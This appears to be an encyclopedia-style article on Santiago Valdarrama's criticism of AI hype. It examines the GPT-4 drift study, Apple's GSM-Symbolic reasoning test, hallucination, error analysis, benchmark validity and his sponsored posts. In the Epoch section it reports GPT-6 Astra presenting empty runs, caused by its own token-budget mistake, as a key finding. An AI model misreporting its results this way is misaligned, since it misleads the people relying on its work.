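# Santiago Valdarrama's criticism of AI hype and overstated claims about large language models

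## Who Santiago Valdarrama is and what they argue

Santiago Valdarrama is a machine learning engineer and teacher who writes about artificial intelligence on X as Santiago (@svpino). Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Valdarrama uses AI tools every day, teaches other engineers to build with them and promotes some of them for sponsors. Valdarrama also disputes many claims that companies and enthusiasts make about these tools, especially that anyone can now build serious software without understanding it and that programmers will soon have no work.

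### Career, teaching and audience

Valdarrama is from Cuba and earned a degree in information technology at the University of Camagüey in 2004. In an interview from about 2021, DataTalks.Club's *From Software Engineering to Machine Learning*, Valdarrama recalled first getting internet access there around 2000 or 2001. Before that, students had only a couple of books and what other people knew. Valdarrama moved to the United States in May 2009.

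According to a career summary on GitHub signed Santiago, Valdarrama joined Levatas in October 2010 as a senior software engineer, then became director of engineering in 2016 and director of computer vision (getting computers to interpret images) in 2018. Projects from those years include a program that watched a video feed and flagged break-ins at an amusement park, and another that let the robot Spot react to what its cameras picked up. Levatas's main product at the time added human review to the output of machine learning models, a service that has a market only because models make mistakes. Valdarrama was the chief contributor to the product's core code.

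Valdarrama came to machine learning late, starting a master's degree at Georgia Tech with no interest in the subject and finishing in 2019 with a specialisation in it. When the DataTalks.Club interviewer called this a "transition", Valdarrama preferred to describe it as adding a skill to those a software engineer already has. Valdarrama said the classmates who failed the machine learning course failed because they couldn't turn ideas into code, which was a bigger obstacle than the mathematics everyone feared. The interview took place more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so Valdarrama's belief that the ability to build software decides who succeeds predates the hype Valdarrama now argues against.

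Valdarrama also sells a live online course on this, which started in March 2023 and is advertised on ML School's sales page, *Learn to Build AI & Machine Learning Systems That Don't Suck*. The course costs $500, runs for six sessions over three weeks and, by Valdarrama's count, has had more than 2,000 graduates. The syllabus covers why models with 90% accuracy are often useless. In the break-in detector example, if thieves come on one night in a hundred, a program that never raises the alarm is useless but still right 99% of the time. The syllabus also covers severe failures that a single metric can hide, and testing that catches problems before users do.

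Valdarrama has three decades of experience according to the sales page, "more than two" according to the GitHub summary, and 25 years according to a post from August 2023, so the difference is mostly rounding. Valdarrama also freelances and runs a YouTube channel and a newsletter, both called Underfitted after the term for a model too simple for its data. Reletter's directory entry for *Underfitted* listed 27 newsletter issues in December 2024. One from that autumn has the fairly modest title "I'm spending 20-30% less time writing (better) code".

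Valdarrama's large audience is on X. LunarCrush's *@svpino Santiago*, a social media analytics company's page of his posts, listed about 437,500 followers in February 2026. SuperX, a similar service, listed about 448,000 in late April, along with more than 49,000 posts. Not all of these followers came for machine learning. His most viewed post in SuperX's data, with 49.3 million views, is a single line from July 2024 predicting that Apple would "blow everyone out of the water".

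### Language models, benchmarks and production systems

Most of the claims in dispute concern large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. An LLM is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It works on short pieces of text called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given everything so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow. The software picks one, usually a likely one, appends it and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of many small predictions:

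P(answer) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

To predict text about history or Python well, a program needs a lot of what a person would call knowledge of those subjects. That is why a program trained to predict text can answer questions and write code that runs. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions rather than just continue the text.

The same procedure explains why models hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. The model calculates what is likely to come next in a text, and no step checks the result against the world. This rarely matters for a famous person's date of birth, because the right date appears so often in the training text that it is also the likely continuation. For an obscure person, the model may have no date to reproduce, but a date is still the likely continuation of "She was born on", so the model may produce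 a wrong one that looks exactly like a correct answer. Extra training can make a model more likely to decline to answer when it lacks a fact, and a search tool can supply the fact. Both make hallucination less common but don't eliminate it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A model that solves 400 of 500 programming problems scores 80%. That is good evidence of how well it handles those problems, but weaker evidence of how well it would handle a company's own work, which may be quite different. The score also doesn't show how serious the 100 failures were. Code that looks right but silently corrupts a customer's records is far worse than code that crashes immediately, yet the benchmark may count both the same.

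On 30 January 2026, Valdarrama gave an example of how a working prototype can fail as a production system, meaning software that real users depend on. A team builds a prototype on DeepSeek, a Chinese LLM that anyone can download and run, and it works. The team follows an online guide to deploy it and invites some users, but response times shoot up and the whole system halts. The team blames DeepSeek and starts again with another model. Valdarrama argues that the fault is "always" in the infrastructure for serving many people at once, never in the model. "Always" is too strong for a claim based on one consultant's clients, though there were a fair number of them, as Valdarrama said such work made up half of all their consulting at the time. A production system has to handle strangers, heavy traffic and requests that nobody thought of, whereas a demo only has to work once with its author at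 the keyboard.

### The enthusiastic posts of early 2023

Valdarrama was enthusiastic about ChatGPT at first. On 4 January 2023, some weeks after its release, Valdarrama described giving it more than 200 lines of complicated JavaScript and asking it to rewrite the program in Python. Two minutes later Valdarrama had code that "worked flawlessly" and, by Valdarrama's estimate, had saved a couple of days of work. The next day Valdarrama posted what became one of the account's best-known lines: "AI will not replace you. A person using AI will." On 6 January Valdarrama opened a 16-part thread on 11 ways in which ChatGPT saved hours of work every day. In it, Valdarrama warned programmers that they would "never outcompete" people who used AI effectively. Valdarrama posted the thread again in February.

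Two posts from that spring went further, making the kind of sweeping claims that Valdarrama later mocked in other people. On 14 March Valdarrama declared Instagram dead and predicted that within three to five years AI would generate "every single image in social media". As worded, a single ordinary photograph posted in 2028 would refute that prediction. On 23 April Valdarrama wrote that a new way of studying would "change education forever". Students would paste a lesson into ChatGPT, have it write questions, answer them, and ask it to evaluate the answers. The last step depends on the model marking correctly, and a student still learning the material would have trouble noticing when it doesn't.

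The posts were widely viewed. LunarCrush credits the slogan of 5 January with 5.3 million "engagements", the thread of 6 January with 5.4 million (and its February rerun with another 2.1 million) and the education post with about 842,000. Engagements are LunarCrush's own measure, and the term overstates how much people responded. Infantem, a third-party guide to the company's metrics, defines the closely related "interactions" as everything publicly measurable, including views. SuperX's figures for the slogan support this reading, with 5.34 million views and about 53,000 likes, reposts, replies, quotes and bookmarks combined, or roughly one visible response per hundred views. By one measure of usefulness, the thread did better than the slogan, with nearly 27,000 bookmarks compared with about 2,300.

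Valdarrama's case for AI drew almost entirely on programming. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, noted that all the examples in one of Valdarrama's LinkedIn posts concerned software development. Downes added to the case for AI with other examples: translation, transcription, sorting a news feed and cleaning up photographs. The narrow range also matters for Valdarrama's criticism of AI hype, because Valdarrama's first-hand knowledge is of how these tools behave in software work.

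### The position in outline, and the case against it

Valdarrama was still enthusiastic about AI in February 2026, writing on 2 February that nothing in memory had been as exciting as Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. A coding agent is a model that plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps. By then Valdarrama had also developed an argument about when such tools work. On 4 February Valdarrama wrote that most companies would "laugh you out of the room" at a proposal to replace people with an unsupervised AI process, but that something as simple as a human approval step makes many uses feasible. Another post that day complained that people were shipping AI-generated code without looking at it, although models "still make a ton of mistakes". On 10 February Valdarrama reported having built a couple of dozen agents, three of which were in production, and estimated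 that building the agent was a fifth of the work, with deployment and upkeep making up the rest. On 13 February Valdarrama advised learners to study what other people did "to turn a demo into a system".

Overall, Valdarrama argues that AI tools are valuable, that many of the claims people make for them are false, and that engineering skill decides whether they work in practice. The January 2023 slogan already made part of this argument by attributing the advantage to the person using the tool. The position also suits someone who teaches engineering for a living. Valdarrama's 1 February post saying that those who master the fundamentals "are the ones who will win" was an advertisement for the course, and the post about the three working agents opened a thread promoting a partner's deployment platform. This doesn't make the position wrong, but it does mean that Valdarrama's own reports from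 the field can't settle the matter.

The best argument for the people Valdarrama criticises is based on how fast AI is improving. In *Some Thoughts on Teaching Machine Learning post-ChatGPT*, Belkin writes that abilities that had seemed perhaps centuries away became nearly routine within three years, and that the most advanced models can match top human performers on Olympiad-level problems in mathematics, physics and programming. If progress is that fast, a model whose limits are carefully reported today may be replaced within months. A company that plans around those limits will plan badly, and an enthusiast who overstates what today's model can do may describe next year's model better than a critic who is accurate about today's.

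Valdarrama has conceded much of this. On 27 January 2026, Valdarrama quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that coding agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" around December 2025, and added "I agree". A week later, Valdarrama joked about Claude Code "one-shotting" things (completing them from a single instruction) after Valdarrama had called them impossible for AI.

The concession does not excuse a false claim about the present. If a company announces that its product does a job today and the product can't, next year's version doesn't make the announcement true. For forecasts, the disagreement is about why agents fail. If they fail because the model writes poor code, better models should fix the problem. If they fail because a company has no tests, no way to undo a bad release and nobody checking the output, a better model might seem to change little. Valdarrama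 prefers this second argument, though it may be weaker than it looks. On 9 February 2026, Valdarrama was pleased to report that agents now set up user accounts and monitor performance, tasks that are part of the four-fifths of the work that isn't building the product.

### The surviving record

Most of the evidence for Valdarrama's views is in short posts, and the collections of them are sparse. LunarCrush's page holds roughly 150 posts out of more than 49,000. More than half date from the three months before the company compiled it in February 2026, and only about a dozen are from 2023. The older posts were included because they were popular, which is why the page has remarks about laptops and tipping as well as AI. Provocative one-liners do well in such a selection, while quieter corrections and qualifications would probably be left out. Nobody can tell from the page how often Valdarrama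 praised or criticised AI. An apparent change of tone between two years might partly reflect a change in what readers liked.

LunarCrush's copies of the posts are damaged. It cuts long posts short and blanks out many numbers, including the version numbers of models. Pictures are missing, so a post of 16 May 2024 with 3.7 million engagements consists only of the words "This is not funny anymore", with nothing to show what they refer to. LunarCrush also runs quoted posts into Valdarrama's own without marking the join. For example, the sentence "I am very pro AI but this message isn't accurate" appears under Valdarrama's name on 5 February 2026 and would summarize the whole position well, but Valdarrama was quoting somebody else.

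## Are language models reliable, and do they reason?

Two of Valdarrama's most widely read criticisms of language models each rely on a single study. In July 2023 he wrote that GPT-4 was getting worse, and in October 2024 he wrote that LLMs don't reason. In both posts he claimed more than the study supported, and other researchers soon found problems in the studies too.

### Was GPT-4 getting worse?

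On 19 July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Valdarrama wrote that the model was "getting worse over time, not better". He said that people had previously had only anecdotes, but that a study now showed the June version was "objectively worse". DailyAI, which reproduced the post, reported that it had 5.4 million views.

In the study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, the Stanford and Berkeley computer scientists Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. They could do this because OpenAI kept dated copies of its models available to programmers. They began with four tasks: maths problems, sensitive questions, writing code and visual puzzles. Each maths problem was to determine whether a number such as 17077 is prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. GPT-4 got 97.6% right in March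 and 2.4% in June. DW reported that GPT-3.5 improved from 7.4% to 86.8%.

A score of 2.4% is suspiciously low, because random guessing between two possible answers would get about half of them right. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 test numbers were prime. On such a set, a program that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "not prime" scores 0%. Neither program checks whether a number is prime, and both would score 50% on a set that was half prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 numbers that weren't prime, the pattern reversed. GPT-4 had mostly answered "prime" in March and "not prime" in June, whatever the number, while GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction.

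Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-primes of their own. On the balanced set, GPT-4 fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, about what a program that always answers "not prime" would get. They drew the new non-primes at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of the non-primes in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A program that called those "not prime" and everything else "prime" would also score about 84%, so the March score may not reflect real skill. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors, so this shortcut couldn't help in their test.

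Even so, GPT-4 had changed for the worse. The researchers had asked for step-by-step working, which GPT-4 supplied in March but skipped in June, when its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The effect is clearer in a second maths task that they added, counting "happy" numbers. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. GPT-4's accuracy at counting the happy numbers in a short interval fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. The March version scored only 27% when it wasn't asked for the working, so writing out the steps had improved its accuracy.

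Other results went up, or went down for trivial reasons. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. When Chen and colleagues removed these marks, the June version scored 70% and the March version still scored 52%, so the code itself had improved. GPT-4's score on a medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the June version corrected some old mistakes while making new ones.

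Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour. A model gets its capabilities from months of expensive initial training, which the company doesn't repeat. The cheaper training that companies regularly do afterwards changes which of those capabilities the model displays for a given request. By their account, GPT-4 could probably still count happy numbers in June, but no longer did so when asked in the same words. James Zou, one of the study's three authors, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether either model was getting better or worse.

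The study showed behaviour drift, a change over time in how a model offered under one name answers the same questions, but it didn't show that GPT-4 was "objectively worse". Drift is still a serious problem for anyone building on a model. Software that ran GPT-4's code exactly as it arrived would have broken in June, even though the code inside the formatting marks was better. The programmer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had declined, but complained, in a comment quoted in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced* (2023), that OpenAI published no release notes to tell developers what had changed. This criticism is better than the one in Valdarrama's post, and closer to Valdarrama's later writing about production systems.

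### Apple's arithmetic test

Narayanan and Kapoor also noticed that the March version of GPT-4 produced what looked like reasoning but skipped the essential step. It would list every prime it needed to divide by, then write that none of them divided the number, without doing any of the divisions.

Valdarrama's second claim is that this is all LLMs ever do. A post on 11 October 2024 read, "Large Language Models don't reason. Thank you Apple". LunarCrush credits it with about 970,000 engagements. The thanks were evidently for *GSM-Symbolic*, a paper released that month by a mostly Apple team (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024).

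The team started from GSM8K, a benchmark of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems. Because it is so popular, developers may have accidentally trained models on its questions, so a high score could reflect memorization. The researchers turned 100 of the problems into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 different ways. Someone who can solve a problem about 31 building blocks should be able to solve it for 45. They also made harder versions with extra steps, and versions with one irrelevant clause added.

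In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Two of the models subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185. One was o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to work through problems at length before answering.

The researchers tested 25 models. These are the scores of four of them, as percentages:

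| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses to work through | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The irrelevant clause hurt every model badly. The other results in the table fit "don't reason" less well. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, did much worse as the problems got longer, but the results for o1-preview, the strongest of the four, hardly changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues were also more careful than the post. They hypothesized that LLMs can't reason logically, and concluded that what the models do "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching".

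Critics first went after the drop that came from changing names and numbers. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues, in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, pointed out that some variation between sets of questions is just chance. If a model has probability p of getting each of N questions right, its score varies from set to set with a standard deviation of

√(N × p × (1 − p)) = √(100 × 0.82 × 0.18) ≈ 3.8 questions

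for a model like Phi-3.5-mini. Among 50 sets, chance alone would typically put the best and worst scores about 17 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found a gap of around 15 points and called it evidence of fragile reasoning.

Ivanova and colleagues also found that the new problems could be harder than the old ones. In the Apple paper's example template, the original problem has 62 toys, while the new versions have between 100 and 500. Models, like people, make more mistakes with larger sums. From separate addition tests, Ivanova and colleagues estimated that the larger numbers in this template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points even if it reasoned perfectly, which is most of the 5.9 points it lost across the benchmark. This was only one template out of 100, and the same calculation for a Llama model gave only 0.8 points. But Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026),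 in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked the whole set and found that the new numbers did tend to be larger. They retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only 8, and the larger numbers accounted for half of those.

In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but say that extensive testing of this kind would add little to their main point. This is a strange reply, because the paper is about whether benchmark scores are reliable.

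None of this explains why irrelevant clauses lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points. Apple didn't release those questions, so for *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 new ones and tested GPT-4o and two Claude models on them. The scores fell almost exactly as far as in 2024. The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to remove every question whose added clause a sensible person might think relevant, such as a note that officials had reviewed three of a player's baskets and counted them as two-pointers. On the 117 questions left, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from no loss.

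GPT-4o was in both experiments, so an improved model can't explain why the drop nearly vanished. That suggests that many of the "errors" were reasonable readings of badly written questions. Apple's printed examples suggest that this doesn't explain all of them. One question mentions small kiwis, which still count as kiwis. In another, o1-preview was asked for the current cost of some school supplies but used last year's prices. The filter was also rough. Opus kept 36% of the questions when it did the screening, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, and 117 questions are too few to rule out a real loss of a few points.

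### Proofs and physics in 2026

The Apple test covered models from 2024, and newer ones have done things that are hard to describe without the word "reason". On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

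The Lean and Mathlib communities, the volunteers and researchers who maintain Lean's mathematical library, certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled it. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved the library's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted, and several independently written programs checked the logic. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) pointed out that nobody had yet understood the proof, but everyone could be sure it was correct.

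Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal, stressing novelty to exclude memorised solutions. Claude could not have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because there was none. Nor could it have relied on the kind of working that GPT-4 produced in March 2023, because Lean rejects a proof that includes a division that was never actually done.

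The results in physics are more mixed. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on unpublished research-level problems, with the tools they would have in real use. It marked only the final answers, so an agent could get credit for a right answer reached by a bad argument. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on problems marked part by part. Some of these problems changed the theoretical conditions of a published result, roughly as Apple did with school arithmetic. Without tools, the models got between 19% and 74% of the changed problems completely right. Tools helped four of the five, but the models still made conceptual errors and left out parts of arguments.

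People who argue about whether LLMs reason often mean different things by the word. If reasoning means working out a correct answer in many steps to a problem nobody has solved before, then LLMs can do it, and Valdarrama's one-line conclusion is false. If reasoning must also be dependable, so that an irrelevant remark or a changed condition doesn't cause a wrong answer, then models do it to varying degrees. In 2024 Apple found a real weakness in how dependably models reason, though it was smaller than Apple's scores suggested, and the physics results show that some of it remains.

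Others mean that the model understands the problem, or applies rules as a calculator does, rather than just matching patterns. Test scores can't settle whether it does, because pattern matching good enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis would produce the same 17 million lines. But dependability matters most to an engineer deciding whether to put a model into a product, and "don't reason" is a poor way to say that models aren't dependable enough.

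### Fact-checking ChatGPT

Valdarrama complained more directly about reliability on 19 December 2025, writing in a post that ChatGPT seemed to have become "dumber" over the previous couple of weeks. Valdarrama found it wordy and repetitive, had to "fact-check every single thing it says" because it changed its answers so often, and was thinking of switching to Google's Gemini.

Valdarrama is more careful in this post than in the one from 2023. He begins by asking "Is it just me", and suggests that the cause might be heavier use and harder questions. Willison had given much the same explanation for the 2023 complaints, saying that people noticed more flaws once the novelty wore off. One user's impression over two weeks can't show that ChatGPT had got worse, and Valdarrama didn't claim that it could.

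The need to check has a more general cause, which is that models hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of scoring models encourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing somebody's birthday, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so developers who train and choose models by such scores will favour the ones that guess. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would earn 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average, and the model would score better by answering "I don't know".

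Even a model that is usually right can leave its user with a lot of checking. If each statement in an answer has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with 30 statements has about a 55% chance of containing no mistakes (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). A user who needs the whole answer to be correct has to check all 30.

The mathematicians who certified the Riemann proof used programs to check all of it. No existing program can do the same for a page of history or tax advice. Code is in between, because automated tests catch some mistakes and miss others.

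## Product launches, benchmark scores and paid promotion

On 6 October 2025, an X user announced that OpenAI had "just killed n8n", a tool for linking apps into automated workflows. Valdarrama quoted the post and added nine mock announcements, including that ChatGPT had killed Google, GPT-5 had killed software engineering and tablets had killed laptops. LunarCrush reports 1.6 million engagements with his post.

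Valdarrama is joking, but people do constantly announce that one product has killed another, and they are usually wrong, so the next announcement needs evidence. His list is selective, since the same joke wouldn't work for film cameras, which digital cameras largely replaced. It also treats "killed" as all or nothing. Laptops didn't kill desktops, but they took most of the market, and a company that sold only desktops would have been right to worry.

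Valdarrama writes this way too. Less than six weeks earlier he had called "pip install", the usual command for adding Python packages, "dead" and told readers to use a newer tool called uv. In August 2023 he asked whether Python could "survive" Mojo, a new language that was 35,000 times faster by its maker's own benchmarks. On 6 February 2026 he wrote twice within about three hours that prompt engineering was dead and that what mattered now was context, the background information a model gets along with a request. Both times he then explained how to install Augment Code's Context Engine.

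Valdarrama's more serious objection to launch hype is that managers may act on it. On 5 February 2026 he wrote that managers who fire their teams because "rando42 said coding is dead" more or less deserve what happens next. He was replying to a user who complained that senior managers believe such posts because they get a lot of likes. Neither named a company that had fired a team for this reason.

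### Why was Anthropic still hiring engineers?

On 24 January 2026 Valdarrama asked why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "keeps saying Software Engineering is dead" while the company still hires software engineers. Amodei had spoken at the World Economic Forum in Davos a few days earlier. According to *We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do* (Rahul M, 2026), he began with "I think… I don't know…" and then said that models "might" be six to twelve months away from doing "most, maybe all" of an engineer's work from end to end. *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers* (Small, 2026) reported that he also said he was unsure about the speed.

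Much of this hedging soon disappeared. Small's article opens by describing engineers as a possible "extinct species", and Fortune (2026) reported Amodei saying that they were six to twelve months from being "obsolete". Valdarrama went further and described their demise as already happening. He had the direction right, though, because if a model does all of a job, there isn't much of the job left.

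The best reply to Valdarrama's question is that a company can need engineers now and expect not to need them later. Somebody hired in January 2026 could do at least six months of useful work before the forecast came true, which may be reason enough to hire them. Vacancies in January 2026 therefore could not refute the forecast, but it will look bad if Anthropic is still hiring people to do the same work after the twelve months run out in January 2027.

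Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave a different reply, which Willison (2026) reprinted on 14 February. He said that somebody has to prompt the models, talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and decide what to build, and that great engineers are "more important than ever". ITPro counted 24 open jobs at Anthropic in product engineering and design and 26 more for infrastructure software engineers, even though Cherny said that Claude wrote effectively all the code for most of the company's products.

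Cherny's reply is close to Valdarrama's view that writing code is only part of the job. It is harder to reconcile with Amodei's "maybe all", because engineers also talk to customers and decide what to build. Platformer describes a similar disagreement between Cherny, who thinks the end of software engineering as we know it has begun, and Google's James Manyika, who argues that technology has become better at automating tasks but not jobs.

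Anthropic's hiring had changed in a way that fits the forecast. In late January, Fortune reported that Cherny's team now recruited mostly generalists, because the model could "fill in the details" that specialists used to supply. A month later, the magazine quoted his prediction that the title "software engineer" would start to disappear by the end of the year. Cherny had not edited a line of code by hand since November, but he still checked what Claude wrote.

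### Error analysis instead of ready-made scores

Valdarrama's complaint about scores is more useful than his complaint about launches because it includes a method. In a post from the summer of 2025 signed Santiago, he told developers to stop judging their AI applications by ready-made metrics such as relevance, hallucination rate, correctness, completeness and coherence. He had seen applications scoring very well on all of them and "still failing to produce good results". He recommended error analysis, in which developers read an application's failures, sort them into types and measure those types. Instead of "completeness", for example, a developer might measure how often replies contain every relevant field or use the right time zone.

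In a hypothetical example, a company's assistant arranges meetings by email. A second model grades its replies from 1 to 5. They average 4.7 for relevance and 4.8 for coherence, but customers keep missing their meetings.

1. The team takes a random sample of 200 real conversations.
2. Somebody who knows how the meetings should have been arranged reads every reply and notes what is wrong with it, without using a list of expected faults.
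3. The team sorts the notes into types. It finds 30 replies with the wrong time, 9 without a meeting link and 5 with other faults.
4. It looks for what the largest group has in common. All 30 wrong times come from the 60 conversations in which the participants were in different time zones.
5. It writes a yes-or-no check for that fault, which a program can run on every reply: does the time match the calendar entry when converted to the recipient's time zone?
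6. It fixes the cause, perhaps by having ordinary code convert the times, and measures again on new conversations.

The two error rates are

wrong times, all conversations: 30 / 200 = 15%

wrong times, different time zones: 30 / 60 = 50%

The assistant is therefore no better than a coin toss for customers abroad. The general grades didn't show this because "Your call with Ana is at 3 pm on Tuesday" is relevant and coherent whether or not the call is at 3 pm. Because the count covers only 200 conversations, the true overall rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 20%.

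Valdarrama goes too far in writing that ready-made metrics "don't" work. A correctness score would catch the wrong times if the grader had the calendar. A sudden fall in a general score can also warn a team of a fault it has never seen, whereas a custom check only finds the fault it was written for. Models drift, as GPT-4 did in 2023, so a team has to read new failures from time to time. Custom checks also can't be used to compare products, because no two companies use the same ones, and this is the main reason public benchmarks exist.

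### Do benchmark scores predict real work?

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. Its graders marked each result against a list of requirements they would expect an employee to meet. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

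They stress that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it. In one, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Error analysis is meant to catch this sort of mistake, since anyone who read a few of the empty runs would have seen what went wrong.

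Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the employee standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the top two scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that combines many benchmarks. Even the models with the best benchmark scores still needed somebody to check and correct this work.

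A single number can also hide differences between models, because it averages over different skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split the index for the previous pair of models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trailed it in software engineering, 164 to 167. According to Hong and colleagues, benchmarks also diverge from real work because their designers prefer tasks that are easy to mark and developers sometimes train models for the test. Some benchmarks are also bad. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had reviewed four more and found one sound and three flawed, and that another four had published too little information to judge.

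Epoch's results also need some caution, because 11 tasks from one organisation are a small sample of real work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis used 206 professional tasks from fields including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. A software company that picked the overall winner could therefore be disappointed, which is a good argument for Valdarrama's advice to measure one's own application.

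Following the advice can also show that a model does a job well. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step, which it could do safely because it had checked the model on that exact job.

Valdarrama doesn't always follow his own advice. He spent the summer of 2025 telling developers not to trust general scores, but on 26 January 2026 he recommended MiniMax M2.1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, citing scores of 72.5% and 88.6% on two coding benchmarks. He wrote that "this means" the model was also really good at "real engineering work". Benchmark scores are a sensible way to decide which models to try, but they don't justify that conclusion.

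### Sponsors

Some of Valdarrama's recommendations are part of a business arrangement. He doesn't hide this. SuperX's copy of his X profile has a link labelled "Collaborations" where most people put their location. Five companies appear in disclosures in the LunarCrush archive:

| Date | Company | What he was promoting | His word for the arrangement | Where he disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
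| 22 September 2025 | Nebius | Rented AI chips | "collaborating" | Same post |
| 29 January 2026 | Apify | Tools that collect data from websites | "collaborating" | Later post in the thread |
| 5 February 2026 | Genspark | An AI workspace for slides, design and research | "partnering" | Later post in the thread |
| 10 February 2026 | OutSystems | A puzzle contest about building agents | "sponsoring" | Same post |
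| 10 February 2026 | Trigger.dev | A platform for running agents | "collaborating" | Next post in the thread |

Only the OutSystems post uses the word "sponsoring", and none of the five gives an amount. The position of the disclosure matters because many people read only the first post of a thread. The first Apify post had 177,000 engagements. LunarCrush hides the count for the post with the disclosure, as it seems to do for every count below 10,000, so the disclosure probably reached less than 6% of that audience.

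The Genspark thread opens with "Virtual assistants should be scared". The thread also conflicts with Valdarrama's argument a day earlier that companies would laugh at a proposal to replace people with unsupervised AI.

Valdarrama wrote that agents are hard to deploy because they run for minutes or hours, fail at unpredictable points and need to retry intelligently. His next post recommended Trigger.dev, which addresses these problems by having no time limits and offering automatic retries with fine control. The difficulties are real, and an engineer who has faced them is well placed to recommend a solution. But the sponsor's list of features may also have influenced which difficulties he mentioned.

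His 4 February warning about people shipping AI-generated code unread likewise ends by announcing that Qodo had launched a new version "to address this". He had also recommended a Qodo coding extension in January 2025. Neither post mentions an arrangement with the company in LunarCrush's copy, but a disclosure could be missing from the copy or have come later in the thread, so the archive can't show whether Qodo paid for them. The same is true of the two Augment Code threads and of a 10 February post recommending Orchids, an AI app builder, for making "literally any app on any stack". The Orchids claim is surprising because he had insisted in November that nobody could build complex business software this way.

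Sponsors may reward warnings about AI as well as hype, because companies that sell testing, deployment and security have a reason to want customers worried about what AI gets wrong. Criticizing hype is therefore not necessarily against Valdarrama's financial interest. His warnings and his enthusiasm can both help sell something, so neither is more trustworthy just because of its tone.

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT and promised not to take money to influence the answers. Valdarrama joked in reply that Google had made the same promise in an earlier year, evidently meaning that Google hadn't kept it. The joke got about 619,000 engagements. A reader could reasonably be as wary of his product recommendations as he is of OpenAI's promise.

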